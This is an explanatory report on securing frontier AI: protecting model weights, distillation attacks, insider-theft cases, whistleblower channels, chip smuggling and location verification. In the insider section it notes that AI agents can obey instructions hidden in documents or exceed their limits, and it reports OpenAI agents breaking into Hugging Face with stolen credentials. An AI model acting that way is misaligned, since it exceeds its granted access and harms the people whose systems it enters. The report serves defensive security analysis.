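Ordinary encryption protects weights in storage and in transit, but a chip has to decrypt them to use them. An intruder who controls the machine at that moment could read them from memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this with hardware that keeps data encrypted or isolated while it is being used. It matters most to developers who keep their weights in someone else's data centre, because it can also shut out the machine's operator.

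The developer keeps the key that decrypts the model's weights on a separate system. Before releasing the key, that system requires an attestation from the chip, a signed statement identifying the code the chip is running. If the code is on the approved list, the chip receives the key and decrypts the weights inside its protected area. The attestation does not show that the code is safe, so an approved program with a flaw can still leak the weights.

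Products with these features already exist, but Thiergart and colleagues found gaps in them. Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on a protected area in the computer's main processor to isolate memory and check code. The researchers want AI chips that can shut out the main processor without its help. Commercial designs also don't aim to protect against physical attacks on the hardware, which a state might well attempt. In addition, an attacker can combine approved operations to do something that none of them would do alone. For example, reading a number from memory and writing a number to an answer are each harmless, but together they can copy the model. Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, addresses this by having the chip verify the sequence of operations. Alternatively, a company could merge many small operations into a few large ones and check those thoroughly.

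For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts what the field should work on. Confidential computing ranked fourth in importance and a tamper-proof hardware module for holding weights ranked eighth, both as work still to be done. The next table shows how far each defence has progressed.

| Defence | Available now | Still to come |
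|---|---|---|
| Counting copies, encryption, access by role | Ordinary commercial tools | Consistent use |
| Signed code and two-person approval | Ordinary commercial tools | Full enclaves that researchers can work with |
| Limits on outgoing data | Network equipment that can limit rates | Proof that frontier training can work within a tight hardware limit |
| Recomputing answers | Public code and tests on models of up to 32 billion weights | Published results from a frontier service |
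| Confidential computing | Commercial chips that rely partly on the main processor | Chips that isolate themselves and resist physical attack |
| Tamper-proof weight module | Proposals | A working product |

### Why the highest level takes years

A company could add most of the measures in the middle column within months, which fits RAND's estimate for SL3. SL5 takes much longer because it requires new buildings, chips and teams.

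The draft SL5 standard bases its building requirements on the rules that US intelligence agencies follow for rooms where staff handle secret material. Walls, floor and ceiling must form a continuous barrier, normally without windows. Shielding must stop radio signals from escaping, and conditioned power must stop anyone from inferring activity from the electricity supply. Staff enter through double doors that let in only authorised people, and nobody may bring in a wireless device. Designing a data centre this way costs far less than rebuilding one that is already full of working machines.

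Chips take years to design, and Thiergart and colleagues warn that a company that wants new security features must ask the manufacturer before the design is settled. Staffing is slow too, because the company needs enough specially cleared people to keep two in the protected areas at all times.

The draft comes from a task force that wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The task force proposes doing the slow work early, so that a company can switch to the full regime within months of deciding it needs to. The draft allows six months for the switch, and *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, allows three to six. The institute says current best practice does not reach SL5, and that on the present path SL5 will probably arrive too late for the first models that can automate AI research. This supports starting early, although the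 task force has an obvious interest in saying so.

The draft's acknowledgements include OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief, though that does not mean they endorse it. The draft leaves some of its hardest questions open, including whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help and whether even two encryption devices from different suppliers can protect a long-distance link from a state. NIST is developing its own sets of AI controls from the same catalogue, so a company that follows either plan may later have to map its work onto an official version.

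### Copying a model through its answers

To distil a stronger model, a rival sends it many prompts, collects the answers, and trains a weaker model to produce similar ones. The rival can also use the stronger model to grade the weaker model's answers, or to write tasks to train it on.

Distillation transfers skills that are visible in the answers, such as writing code or using software tools. The rival doesn't get the weights or the training methods, and it learns little about abilities it never asked about. It still needs a decent model of its own to start from and chips to train it. The student model often lacks the original's safeguards, because it learns to refuse dangerous requests only if its makers include refusals in the training data, and they may have no reason to.

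Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) is the most detailed public account of large-scale distillation. It accuses three Chinese companies of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and says the companies used resellers that spread the requests across many accounts and cloud platforms. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and replaced those that Anthropic banned.

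This is hard to catch because each account averaged fewer than 700 exchanges, which a busy programmer could easily reach. Limits on outgoing data would not help either. Assuming 1,000 tokens per answer, the whole campaign would have collected about 66 gigabytes, less than 2% of one day's output in the trillion-token example.

Anthropic looks for patterns across accounts. One of its examples is a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. A single request like that is unremarkable, but tens of thousands of close variants from hundreds of coordinated accounts are suspicious, especially if the accounts share payment methods and send their requests at the same times. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek's prompts also asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, which would make good training data. Anthropic says it caught MiniMax's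 campaign while it was still running. MiniMax moved almost half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

In response, Anthropic has built software to spot these patterns, shares its findings with other companies and authorities, and checks some kinds of account more strictly. It is also working on ways to make answers less useful for training without making them worse for customers. This is difficult because a clear explanation helps a student model for much the same reasons it helps a person. The stricter checks also affect honest customers who send thousands of similar requests, for example to test their own software.

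Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and it uses the case to argue for export controls on chips. Its post describes the evidence, such as account data that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, but includes no records that outsiders could check. Just Security reports that OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a US House committee, which makes the pattern more credible, although OpenAI is also a competitor.

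Some facts favour the accused companies. Distillation is a normal technique, and Anthropic acknowledges that frontier companies routinely use it on their own models. Companies also send rivals' models many prompts to compare them with their own. That could explain some of the traffic, but it doesn't explain the false accounts and is a poor explanation for the requests to write out hidden reasoning. DeepSeek's share of the exchanges was about 1%, which seems too small to explain much of its progress. Anthropic's claim that the companies' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on American models may be true, but its figures don't prove it because they measure how much the companies collected, not how much their models improved as a result.

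It is doubtful that any of this legally counts as theft. Anthropic says that the companies broke its terms of service and regional restrictions, which is mainly a matter of contract. US trade secret law allows people to learn a secret by studying a product they obtained lawfully, but not by misrepresentation, so the false accounts could matter a great deal. But a court would first have to accept that answers sold to any customer reveal a secret at all. Copyright is not much help, because American law protects only the work of human authors. Copying the weights without permission would be a much clearer case, since the company keeps them secret and never sells them. Even a favourable American ruling might be hard to enforce against a company in China, so a developer depends more on detection than on the courts.

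### Why ideas are harder to guard

Algorithmic insights are the hardest thing to protect, because a valuable idea can fit in a very small file. With a bandwidth limit of 1 megabyte per second, a 250-kilobyte research report would take a quarter of a second to send. Someone who remembers the report's main point can also pass it on without sending a file.

These ideas are valuable. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that the computing power language models need to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, nearly a threefold improvement each year. A rival that learned a year's worth of these improvements could do the same work with about a third of the chips, which would especially help a country that cannot buy enough of them.

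Brass-Gershovich and colleagues at RAND list 44 ways an attacker could get hold of such ideas and set out five levels of protection to match the five classes of attacker. The experts they consulted thought that routes through people were highly feasible even for the weakest attackers. A researcher may give away too much at a conference or over dinner without meaning harm, and no network control would detect it.

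The main proposed remedy is compartmentalisation, dividing up knowledge so that few people have all of it. At the third level, a company labels its information by sensitivity, separates its networks and runs a programme against insider threats. At the top two levels, it may have to put teams in isolated buildings and restrict researchers' travel and communication. These measures affect everyday work much more than those for weights do, because a company can secure a file without limiting what its researchers say to each other, but protecting an idea requires such limits.

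Secrecy of this kind could also slow the research it protects. Teams that aren't allowed to share their work can repeat each other's mistakes, and a strict company may lose good people to one that lets them publish. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues deliberately don't say which ideas deserve which level. They suggest that a company that thinks its weights are a more likely target than its ideas could reasonably aim for the fourth level for the weights and only the second for the ideas. A sensible compromise might be to compartmentalise the few discoveries that would save a rival the most computing power and leave the rest of the research relatively open.

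### Is guarding the weights worth it if ideas leak?

Expensive protection for a model's weights may seem pointless if ideas leak anyway and rivals can distil the model from its answers. This objection has some force when the rival is a state with plenty of chips and good researchers, because it could use a stolen idea for longer than stolen weights.

Even so, it takes time to turn a method into a model. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company is six months ahead of a rival. If the rival steals the weights, the lead disappears immediately. If it steals only the method, it still needs four months to prepare the data and train a model, so the company keeps four months of its lead. The benefit of protecting the weights shrinks if the rival can train faster, and it disappears if open-weight models have already caught up.

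The objection is much weaker for other thieves. A criminal group that learned how to train a frontier model would still lack the chips and staff to do it, but it might be able to rent enough chips to run a stolen one. Stolen weights would give it all of the model's abilities at once. Distillation is slower, and the copy may be worst at the tasks that the developer's filters block, since the group cannot collect the model's answers to them.

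Protecting weights also protects some ideas, because someone who has the weights can work out part of how the company made the model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore treat weight security as a necessary foundation for protecting ideas. The cheaper measures, such as deleting spare copies and limiting outgoing data where there are no customers to serve, are worth taking even if the ideas leak. The objection is stronger against the most expensive parts of SL5. If a company builds shielded halls for its weights while its researchers discuss their best methods in a shared chat channel, it has probably spent its money in the wrong order.

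## Guarding against compromised insiders

Strict limits on a network do little to stop someone whose job is to work inside it. An insider is anyone who misuses authorised access or is made to, whether an employee, a contractor or a member of a supplier's staff. Insiders often know which files are valuable and which safeguards their colleagues ignore.

### Who the insiders are

Some insiders steal for profit, usually to get a better job or to start a company. Anthony Levandowski took secrets from Google's self-driving car project as he was leaving. In 2020 a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison and called the theft the biggest trade secret crime he had ever seen, according to the US Department of Justice.

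Other insiders work for an outsider who recruited them. Prosecutors said that an aide to Saudi Arabia's crown prince courted Ahmad Abouammo, a US citizen working at Twitter, with a luxury watch and then gave him a "shopping list" of users to track. Abouammo also received $300,000, according to BusinessLIVE's *US trial begins of former Twitter staffer said to be a spy* (2022). A jury convicted him that year. McConnell (2026), in *When Trusted Access Becomes A Threat*, warns that criminals also approach disgruntled or recently dismissed workers on LinkedIn and offer them money tied to the proceeds of an attack.

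A coerced employee acts under threat, perhaps of harm to relatives abroad or exposure of a debt. This person may badly want a way out, so an employer that offers help may learn more than one that only monitors staff. A careless contractor means no harm but might copy work to an unprotected laptop or reuse a password. An attacker can then log in as the contractor, and the activity looks normal.

AI agents are the newest kind of insider. Companies give them credentials, such as passwords and digital keys, so they can write code and search documents as staff do. An agent may obey malicious instructions hidden in a document, or exceed its limits while pursuing a task. The Associated Press (2026) reports that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 used stolen credentials. Each agent should therefore have its own identity instead of an employee's login, with narrow permissions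 that expire when the task ends.

### Three cases

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 to write software for its AI data centres. In May 2022 he began copying confidential documents to a personal cloud account, and he continued for about a year. The documents described Google's AI chips and the systems that combine thousands of them into one supercomputer. They ran to more than 2,000 pages, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Google had software to catch confidential data leaving its network. The department's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* alleges that Ding got past it by copying text into Apple's Notes app and uploading the notes as PDFs.

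Google questioned Ding after he uploaded more files on 2 December 2023, over 18 months after his first uploads. He said they were evidence of his own work and that he did not intend to leave. On 8 December he signed a statement that he had deleted his copies, according to TechTarget's *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets*. That same day, another employee scanned Ding's badge at a Google building while Ding was in China, as security footage later showed (Law360's *Ex-Google Software Engineer Stole AI Secrets, Feds Say* (2024)). Within the next three weeks, Ding downloaded the stolen files to his own computer and resigned. Google locked him out only after learning that he had pitched his own AI company to investors in Beijing.

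In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of stealing trade secrets and of economic espionage. The judge threw out the espionage verdict on 20 August, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He found too little evidence that Ding, when he took the files, knew or intended that this would benefit the Chinese government, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. The theft convictions stood, and on 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day short of 12 months in prison (NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*). Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

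xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued its former engineer Xuechen Li in August 2025. The case rests on the company's allegations. SC Media's commentary *What the recent xAI case taught us about insider risk* says he allegedly downloaded confidential material about xAI's Grok models, deleted logs to cover his tracks and left for a competitor. If he did delete logs, he damaged records that a company needs to work out what a departing employee has taken.

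The third case is also unproven. Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi citizen, joined OpenAI as an engineer in July 2025. Prosecutors allege that around 28 September 2026 he hid an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room. OpenAI found the recorder two days later, examined it and reported him to the FBI, according to Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*. Federal authorities arrested him on 9 October, three days before he was due to fly to Riyadh on a one-way ticket.

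Prosecutors say that Alfozan recorded dozens of meetings over three weeks in September and that his laptop held more than 160 hours of recordings. A recorder in place for two days could account for at most 48 of those hours. Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, citing the Financial Times, reports that a routine check uncovered the recorder. If the allegations are true, most of the recording happened before that check. CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* reports that Alfozan's phone contained photographs of at least one other concealed recorder. Prosecutors also cite messages in which a member of the Saudi royal family urged him to come home and join an AI project.

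Alfozan's lawyers describe him as an overcurious tinkerer with no worse intentions, and say the government has shown no evidence that he worked for Saudi intelligence. They also dispute that he was fleeing, noting that he had an interview for US citizenship on 6 November, according to AFP's *US judge orders engineer held without bail in OpenAI recording device case* (2026). He is charged only with intercepting oral communications. In November prosecutors told the court that they were "not aware of any" evidence of espionage, trade secret theft or work for a foreign government, though they later said that his computer held trade secret material.

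A judge released Alfozan on a $1 million bond late that month, saying that "there is no spy story that we are talking about right now" (The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*). He has pleaded not guilty. As of December, his trial is set for 20 January 2027, but his lawyers want to postpone it.

### What would have stopped them

The table below rates the usual measures against the three cases, assuming for the sake of argument that the allegations against Li and Alfozan are true. The last three columns rate each measure's drawbacks. All the ratings are judgements.

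| Measure | Stops Ding? | Stops Li? | Stops Alfozan? | Cost to research speed | Cost to privacy | Cost to foreign nationals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Need-to-know access | Partly | Partly | No | High | Low | Low, if the job decides access |
| Multi-party authorisation | No | Possibly | No | Moderate | Low | Low |
| Vetting | Only if repeated | Unclear | Unlikely | Slower hiring | High | High |
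| Behaviour monitoring | Probably | Probably | Possibly | Low | High | Moderate |
| Device and room checks | No | No | Partly | Low | Moderate | Low |
| Contractor and leaver rules | Partly | Probably | No | Moderate | Moderate | Low |

Need-to-know access means that people can open only what their current work requires. Google's access rules seem to have been much looser. Ding's lawyers said that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents he copied, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). They argued that these documents were not trade secrets, since the law requires the owner to take reasonable measures to protect a secret. The jury disagreed, but loose access lets future defendants make the same argument. Tighter access would have limited what Ding could take, but it would not have stopped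 him, because his own job covered much of the technology.

The same limits have to apply to a company's AI tools. Prosecutors say Alfozan repeatedly asked Codex, an OpenAI tool, about the company's meetings with Saudi officials. Restrictions on individual documents do very little if a tool can search everything for anyone. The tool should return only what the user could have opened directly.

Multi-party authorisation extends the two-person approval proposed for weight enclaves to other sensitive actions. It works badly for documents that staff read all day, so it would not have stopped Ding. It might have stopped Li if large downloads had needed approval. Checking 30 such requests a day, at ten minutes each, would take five hours of staff time. Approvers also have to ask questions. The employee who scanned Ding's badge may have thought it was a harmless favour.

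Ding and Alfozan would probably both have passed vetting when they were hired. Ding began copying files three years after he joined. Alfozan had lived in California since 2015, had a degree from MIT and had no criminal record. Repeated checks might have flagged Ding, who spent almost five months in China from October 2022 and took part in investor meetings for a start-up there. Asking staff about outside jobs takes little effort, but employers also have to check the answers.

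Foreign nationals bear most of the burden of vetting. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has 5,000 staff, of whom 1,000 are foreign nationals and five are compromised, and that foreign nationals are three times as likely as others to be compromised. About two of the five would then be foreign nationals. If the company dismissed all 1,000 foreign nationals, it would lose about 998 honest people and still have about three compromised staff.

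Alfozan's lawyer, William Pernik, said in The National's *OpenAI employee and Saudi suspect ‘came to the US with a dream’* (2026) that where someone was born "is not evidence of anything". In 2022 the US government ended the China Initiative, a Justice Department campaign against Chinese economic espionage that critics accused of singling out scientists of Chinese origin. It said it would pursue such espionage in other ways, The Wire China reports. Nationality still matters somewhat, because a government can threaten employees' relatives who live within its reach, but that is mainly a reason to offer those employees help. It is fairer to apply the same checks to everyone in a sensitive job, and to ask about ties to foreign governments instead of birthplace.

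Behaviour monitoring had the best chance of catching Ding early. He changed the format of the files but kept sending them to a personal account, so monitoring where data went would have been harder to evade than scanning for confidential files. McConnell also recommends watching for access at odd hours and travel that doesn't fit the job. Logs should go straight to a system the employee cannot alter, which would have defeated the deletion that xAI alleges.

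But such systems produce many false alarms. Suppose the same imaginary company's system catches four of its five compromised insiders each year and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag about 54 people, 50 of them innocent. A flag therefore justifies little more than a conversation or a closer look at the logs. If the system also treated foreign travel or calls home as signs of risk, foreign nationals would make up a disproportionate share of those 50.

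Checking rooms for recorders takes comparatively little effort. OpenAI's routine check found the alleged recorder within two days, and a check before each sensitive meeting might have found earlier ones. A company can also disable unused USB ports and ban personal electronics from a few rooms. The main drawback is the loss of privacy, because cameras in meeting rooms record everyone.

Rules for departing staff matter most in the weeks around a resignation. Google had its best chance on 2 December 2023, when it could have frozen Ding's access and reviewed his earlier uploads, but it accepted a signed promise instead. Under a better rule, a company would close access to sensitive research on the day someone gives notice or is caught copying files, then review what that person took in the previous year. This would make handovers harder, and staff who expect such treatment may hide their plans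 to leave. In California, a company cannot simply forbid departing staff to join a rival, because state law voids most noncompete clauses. Contractors need similar rules, including company-owned machines and accounts that close when the contract ends.

### When talking to outsiders is part of the job

Monitoring may show that an employee shared information with an outsider, but the record can look much the same whether the employee is a spy or is reporting a danger. OpenAI faced this problem in the autumn of 2026.

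On 1 September the technology site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began a leak investigation, and its security team asked three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, to unlock their personal phones. The company fired them about a week later, around the start of October. This account comes from *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times. Balesni says investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher, of being the source and wanted to see the staff's chats with him on the messaging app Signal. Some of those chats were set to disappear. Greenblatt denies leaking anything confidential.

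OpenAI says the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that it did not dismiss them for raising safety concerns. It says its investigation found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what they have described, but has not said publicly what the breach was. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, though this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

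All three researchers deny sharing confidential information outside the company. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, a non-profit that was investigating the Hugging Face break-in. He says OpenAI told him verbally that it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, and gave no details. "[T]alking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted by The Indian Express (2026). Balesni says that he had permission to talk to Greenblatt and that he removed company secrets from the proposal before sharing it with him.

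Wang says OpenAI told her it was firing her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. By her account, she had asked the company nearly a year earlier to remove that access, then opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself, which is hard to reconcile with the reason Wang says she was given. If Wang is right about the dates, OpenAI also failed to apply a simple need-to-know restriction that she had requested herself.

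The public evidence does not show who is right. OpenAI may have proof that it cannot publish without revealing more secrets, but it could have given the researchers a written explanation in confidence, and they say it did not. Because the messages were set to disappear, neither side can now use them to prove or disprove a leak. Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley, and they do protect conversations if a phone is stolen. But a company should provide an encrypted channel that keeps records and require staff to use it for official contact with outside reviewers.

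The underlying disagreement is harder to resolve. The researchers worried about new model designs whose reasoning humans could no longer read, and these designs are also among the secrets a competitor would most want. Under Anthropic's agreement with METR, staff are told to share information freely, except about model architectures, because the risk of a leak is high. This exclusion makes sense for security, but it could keep reviewers from seeing the change that most worries safety staff. One compromise is to tell reviewers how much of a model's reasoning is still readable, and let them test it, without explaining how the design works.

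On 8 October, the three researchers wrote to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, saying that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. OpenAI replied that it encouraged debate about safety and was finalising contracts with outside assessors. Even if the dismissals were justified, fear among the remaining staff could make the company less safe, because a researcher who is unsure what counts as a leak will probably say nothing.

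### What the law protects

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is the main US law written for this situation. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI says it creates "new transparency rules and whistleblower protections at large AI companies" (quoted in Cybernews, *OpenAI hounds AI safety advocate over alleged link to Elon Musk*, 2025).

The act's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, which leaves out many engineers and contractors. These employees must have reasonable cause to believe that the company is creating a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk, or is breaking the act. They can report their concerns to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company who has authority over them or authority to investigate. If an employee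 shows in court that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who reports through it.

Korbak, Balesni and Wang probably held the kind of job that SB 53 covers, and some of their internal warnings might count as protected reports. Their conversations with outside researchers are less likely to qualify, because the act does not list private safety organisations as recipients, nor does it list journalists. An employee who reports a real danger to METR without permission may therefore have less protection than one who reports it to the attorney general.

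The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects people from liability for revealing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. But building a model whose reasoning nobody can read may be dangerous but legal. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill introduced in the Senate in 2025, would close part of this gap by protecting workers, including contractors, who report serious dangers from AI even when no law has been broken.

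### What a safe reporting channel needs

Staff need to know in advance whom they may talk to and about what. Korbak has asked for clear rules on how employees may deal with auditors. A company could write these rules in a few pages, listing approved organisations, approved channels and topics that need permission first. An employee who follows the rules should be safe from punishment even if the outside organisation later leaks.

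The person who receives a report must be able to act on it and must not answer to anyone it accuses. For a complaint about senior executives, that means an independent board member or a public authority. A report should start with a description of the danger and include technical files only if the recipient asks for them and can store them securely. This limits the damage if the person reporting is using the channel as cover for theft. Employees should also be able to call the same channel if someone is threatening them or trying to recruit them, and the company should promise not to fire them for asking for help early.

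The channel must also keep its records confidential. Calvin says that OpenAI, during its lawsuit against Musk, subpoenaed him for his private messages with former OpenAI employees and others. OpenAI was looking for links between Musk and its critics. Calvin objected and handed nothing over. An advocacy group cannot promise that a court will never order it to reveal a source. A lawyer can usually offer stronger protection because legal advice is privileged.

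The security team will sometimes have to investigate someone who has recently reported a danger. If the company then wants to dismiss that person, someone outside the management chain should review the evidence first, and the employee should get the reasons in writing. The company can suspend the person's access to its systems during the review, which might take a few days.

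## Protecting chips, data centres and suppliers

An AI company can vet and monitor its own staff, but it also depends on people it doesn't employ, who make and ship its chips, run its data centres and write much of its software. The table covers this supply chain from the chip factory to the running model.

| Link | What an enemy could take | What it could alter | What it could destroy |
|---|---|---|---|
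| Chip factory | Designs and manufacturing know-how | Chip designs or built-in software | The factory and its specialised machines |
| Shipping and resale | Finished chips | Circuit boards and built-in software | Single shipments |
| Data centre | Weights and stored data | Power and cooling settings | Buildings, chips and power equipment |
| Software suppliers | Passwords and digital keys | Code that the company installs | Files and backups |
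| Data suppliers | Training methods and project plans | Training data | The supply of new data |

Chip factories are the hardest part of the supply chain to replace. TSMC makes most of the leading AI chips in Taiwan, so a war or blockade there could cut off new supplies to every developer at once. An AI company can do little about this except hold spare chips and support factories elsewhere. Chips already in data centres would keep working, so the harm would build up over months.

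### How smugglers move chips

US export rules are meant to keep the best AI chips out of China. Smugglers get around these rules, and they could also supply a thief who needs chips to run stolen model weights.

Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes how chips are usually smuggled into China in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company or distributor in Malaysia or another third country imports the chips legally, relabels them and ships them to China. The shell company then disappears. Shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000. Transformer also cites a Financial Times investigation that found $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China this way in three months.

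Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. The US Department of Justice says that they and others used false shipping papers to export, or try to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025.

At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that is about 5,300 chips. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a model the size of Kimi K3 needs at least 35 of them, and 5,300 chips could run about 150 copies. That would be plenty for a hacking campaign with a stolen model, though a leading developer owns far more chips.

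Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that Nvidia has called the known diversion insignificant next to the computing power China already has. Even if that is true, a few thousand chips could matter a great deal to one thief. Larger cases may also follow. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro in March 2026 for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. Nvidia denies knowing about the scheme.

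### Checking where a chip is

A chip can prove roughly where it is by answering a message quickly. A "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip signs the number with a key that only it holds and sends it back, and the server measures how long the reply took.

A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the answer arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds travelling each way, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server. A smuggler might use a radio link, which carries signals at close to their speed in a vacuum, about 300 kilometres per millisecond. A careful checker would therefore allow for 1,500 kilometres. In general,

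greatest possible distance = round-trip time × signal speed ÷ 2.

Suppose a chip should be in Malaysia and the landmark server is in Singapore. Hong Kong is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a signal needs at least 17 milliseconds to travel there and back, even at the speed of light in a vacuum. A reply within 10 milliseconds therefore rules out Hong Kong and mainland China. But a 30-millisecond reply doesn't prove that the chip has moved, because indirect cable routes and busy network equipment can delay a reply from Malaysia just as much.

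Checking a chip's location by timing its replies to a server works badly near a border. Hanoi is only about 140 kilometres from China, so a server there would need a reply within 0.9 milliseconds to rule out the chip being in China. Ordinary networks often take longer than that, so inspectors would have to visit.

Smugglers could beat the test for a chip in China by extracting its secret key and putting it in a device that answers from Malaysia. Having the device relay messages to the chip would not work, because the detour adds time. Smugglers could also unplug the chip, so any rule has to specify what happens when a chip stops answering. If 1% of 100,000 tracked chips were silent in a month because of repairs, storage or faults, inspectors would have 1,000 cases to investigate.

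Location checks also miss rented computing power, since a forbidden customer can use a chip that stays where its licence says. Some Chinese firms rent Nvidia chips in overseas data centres for this reason, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. A US Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for certain shipments to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to companies based in China (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). Enforcing the rule requires knowing who the customers are and what they run, which is harder than finding the chips.

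### The Chip Security Act and its critics

The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March 2026, by 42 votes to 0 according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025). The bill had not become law by early December 2026.

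On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill. His was the last approval congressional leaders needed, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for half a century.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the act in March. It called the requirements new, untested and possibly unworkable. Chipmakers would also face new compliance costs. Industry groups have asked for proof that the technology works at global scale before any law requires it. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the act, calls this a catch-22 because the companies oppose the deployment that could provide the proof.

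Some evidence counts against the industry's claim that tracking may not work. Researchers have demonstrated delay-based checks on Nvidia's H100 chips. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor of the act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could comply, but never put this in writing. Nvidia has not confirmed his account. The act also allows simpler methods, such as site inspections and sworn statements. In September the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research institute, found that having chips report their location was the cheapest option, according to Infobae.

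Nvidia then moved towards tracking voluntarily. On 30 November, with its chief executive about to face questions in Congress, it said it would require some overseas cloud providers to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which verifies what chips they have and where the chips are. The software already covers more than 100,000 chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. This makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible. But a tool that works for cooperative customers may fail against smugglers who tamper with it, so the request for larger trials is reasonable if it comes with a deadline.

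The act would reveal where a smuggled chip is but wouldn't stop anyone from using it. Foster plans to propose a stricter law next year that would require every advanced chip to verify a licence before it could run. That would make smuggled chips much less useful, but whoever controlled the licensing system, including a hacker who broke into it, could switch off data centres around the world.

### Tampering before delivery

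An enemy who handles a chip before it reaches its owner could tamper with it instead of stealing it. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden show that the US National Security Agency intercepted network equipment in transit, added surveillance implants and sent it on to the buyers. The evidence is much weaker for Bloomberg Businessweek's 2018 report that Chinese spies had hidden tiny chips on Super Micro's circuit boards. Apple, Amazon and Super Micro all denied the report, and nobody has publicly produced such a board.

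A buyer should record serial numbers at the factory, use seals that reveal whether someone has opened a crate, and check on arrival that each machine runs the manufacturer's signed software. These steps catch swapped parts and altered software more easily than small changes to the hardware. Finding those changes may require X-raying the machine or taking it apart, which no company can do for every server.

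Random inspection helps if an attacker has altered many machines. Suppose a company receives 10,000 servers and takes apart 300 at random. If 100 servers contain an implant, the company has about a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only ten do, the chance falls to 26%. A careful attacker would alter as few machines as possible, so the company should also limit what any single server can reach.

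### Why a large site is both safer and more exposed

Training a frontier model works best with many chips close together. Keeping them at one site also makes theft easier to prevent, because the company needs only one perimeter, one set of guards and one group of vetted staff. But an attacker could then destroy the company's computing power by hitting that one site.

The table compares one large site with ten smaller ones. It assumes, using invented numbers, that each site has a 1% chance a year of having its weights stolen and a 5% chance a year of being destroyed, and that the risks are independent.

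| Yearly risk | One site | Ten sites |
|---|---|---|
| A thief takes the weights from at least one site | 1% | About 10% |
| An attack destroys at least one site | 5% | About 40% |
| An attack destroys every site | 5% | Almost zero |

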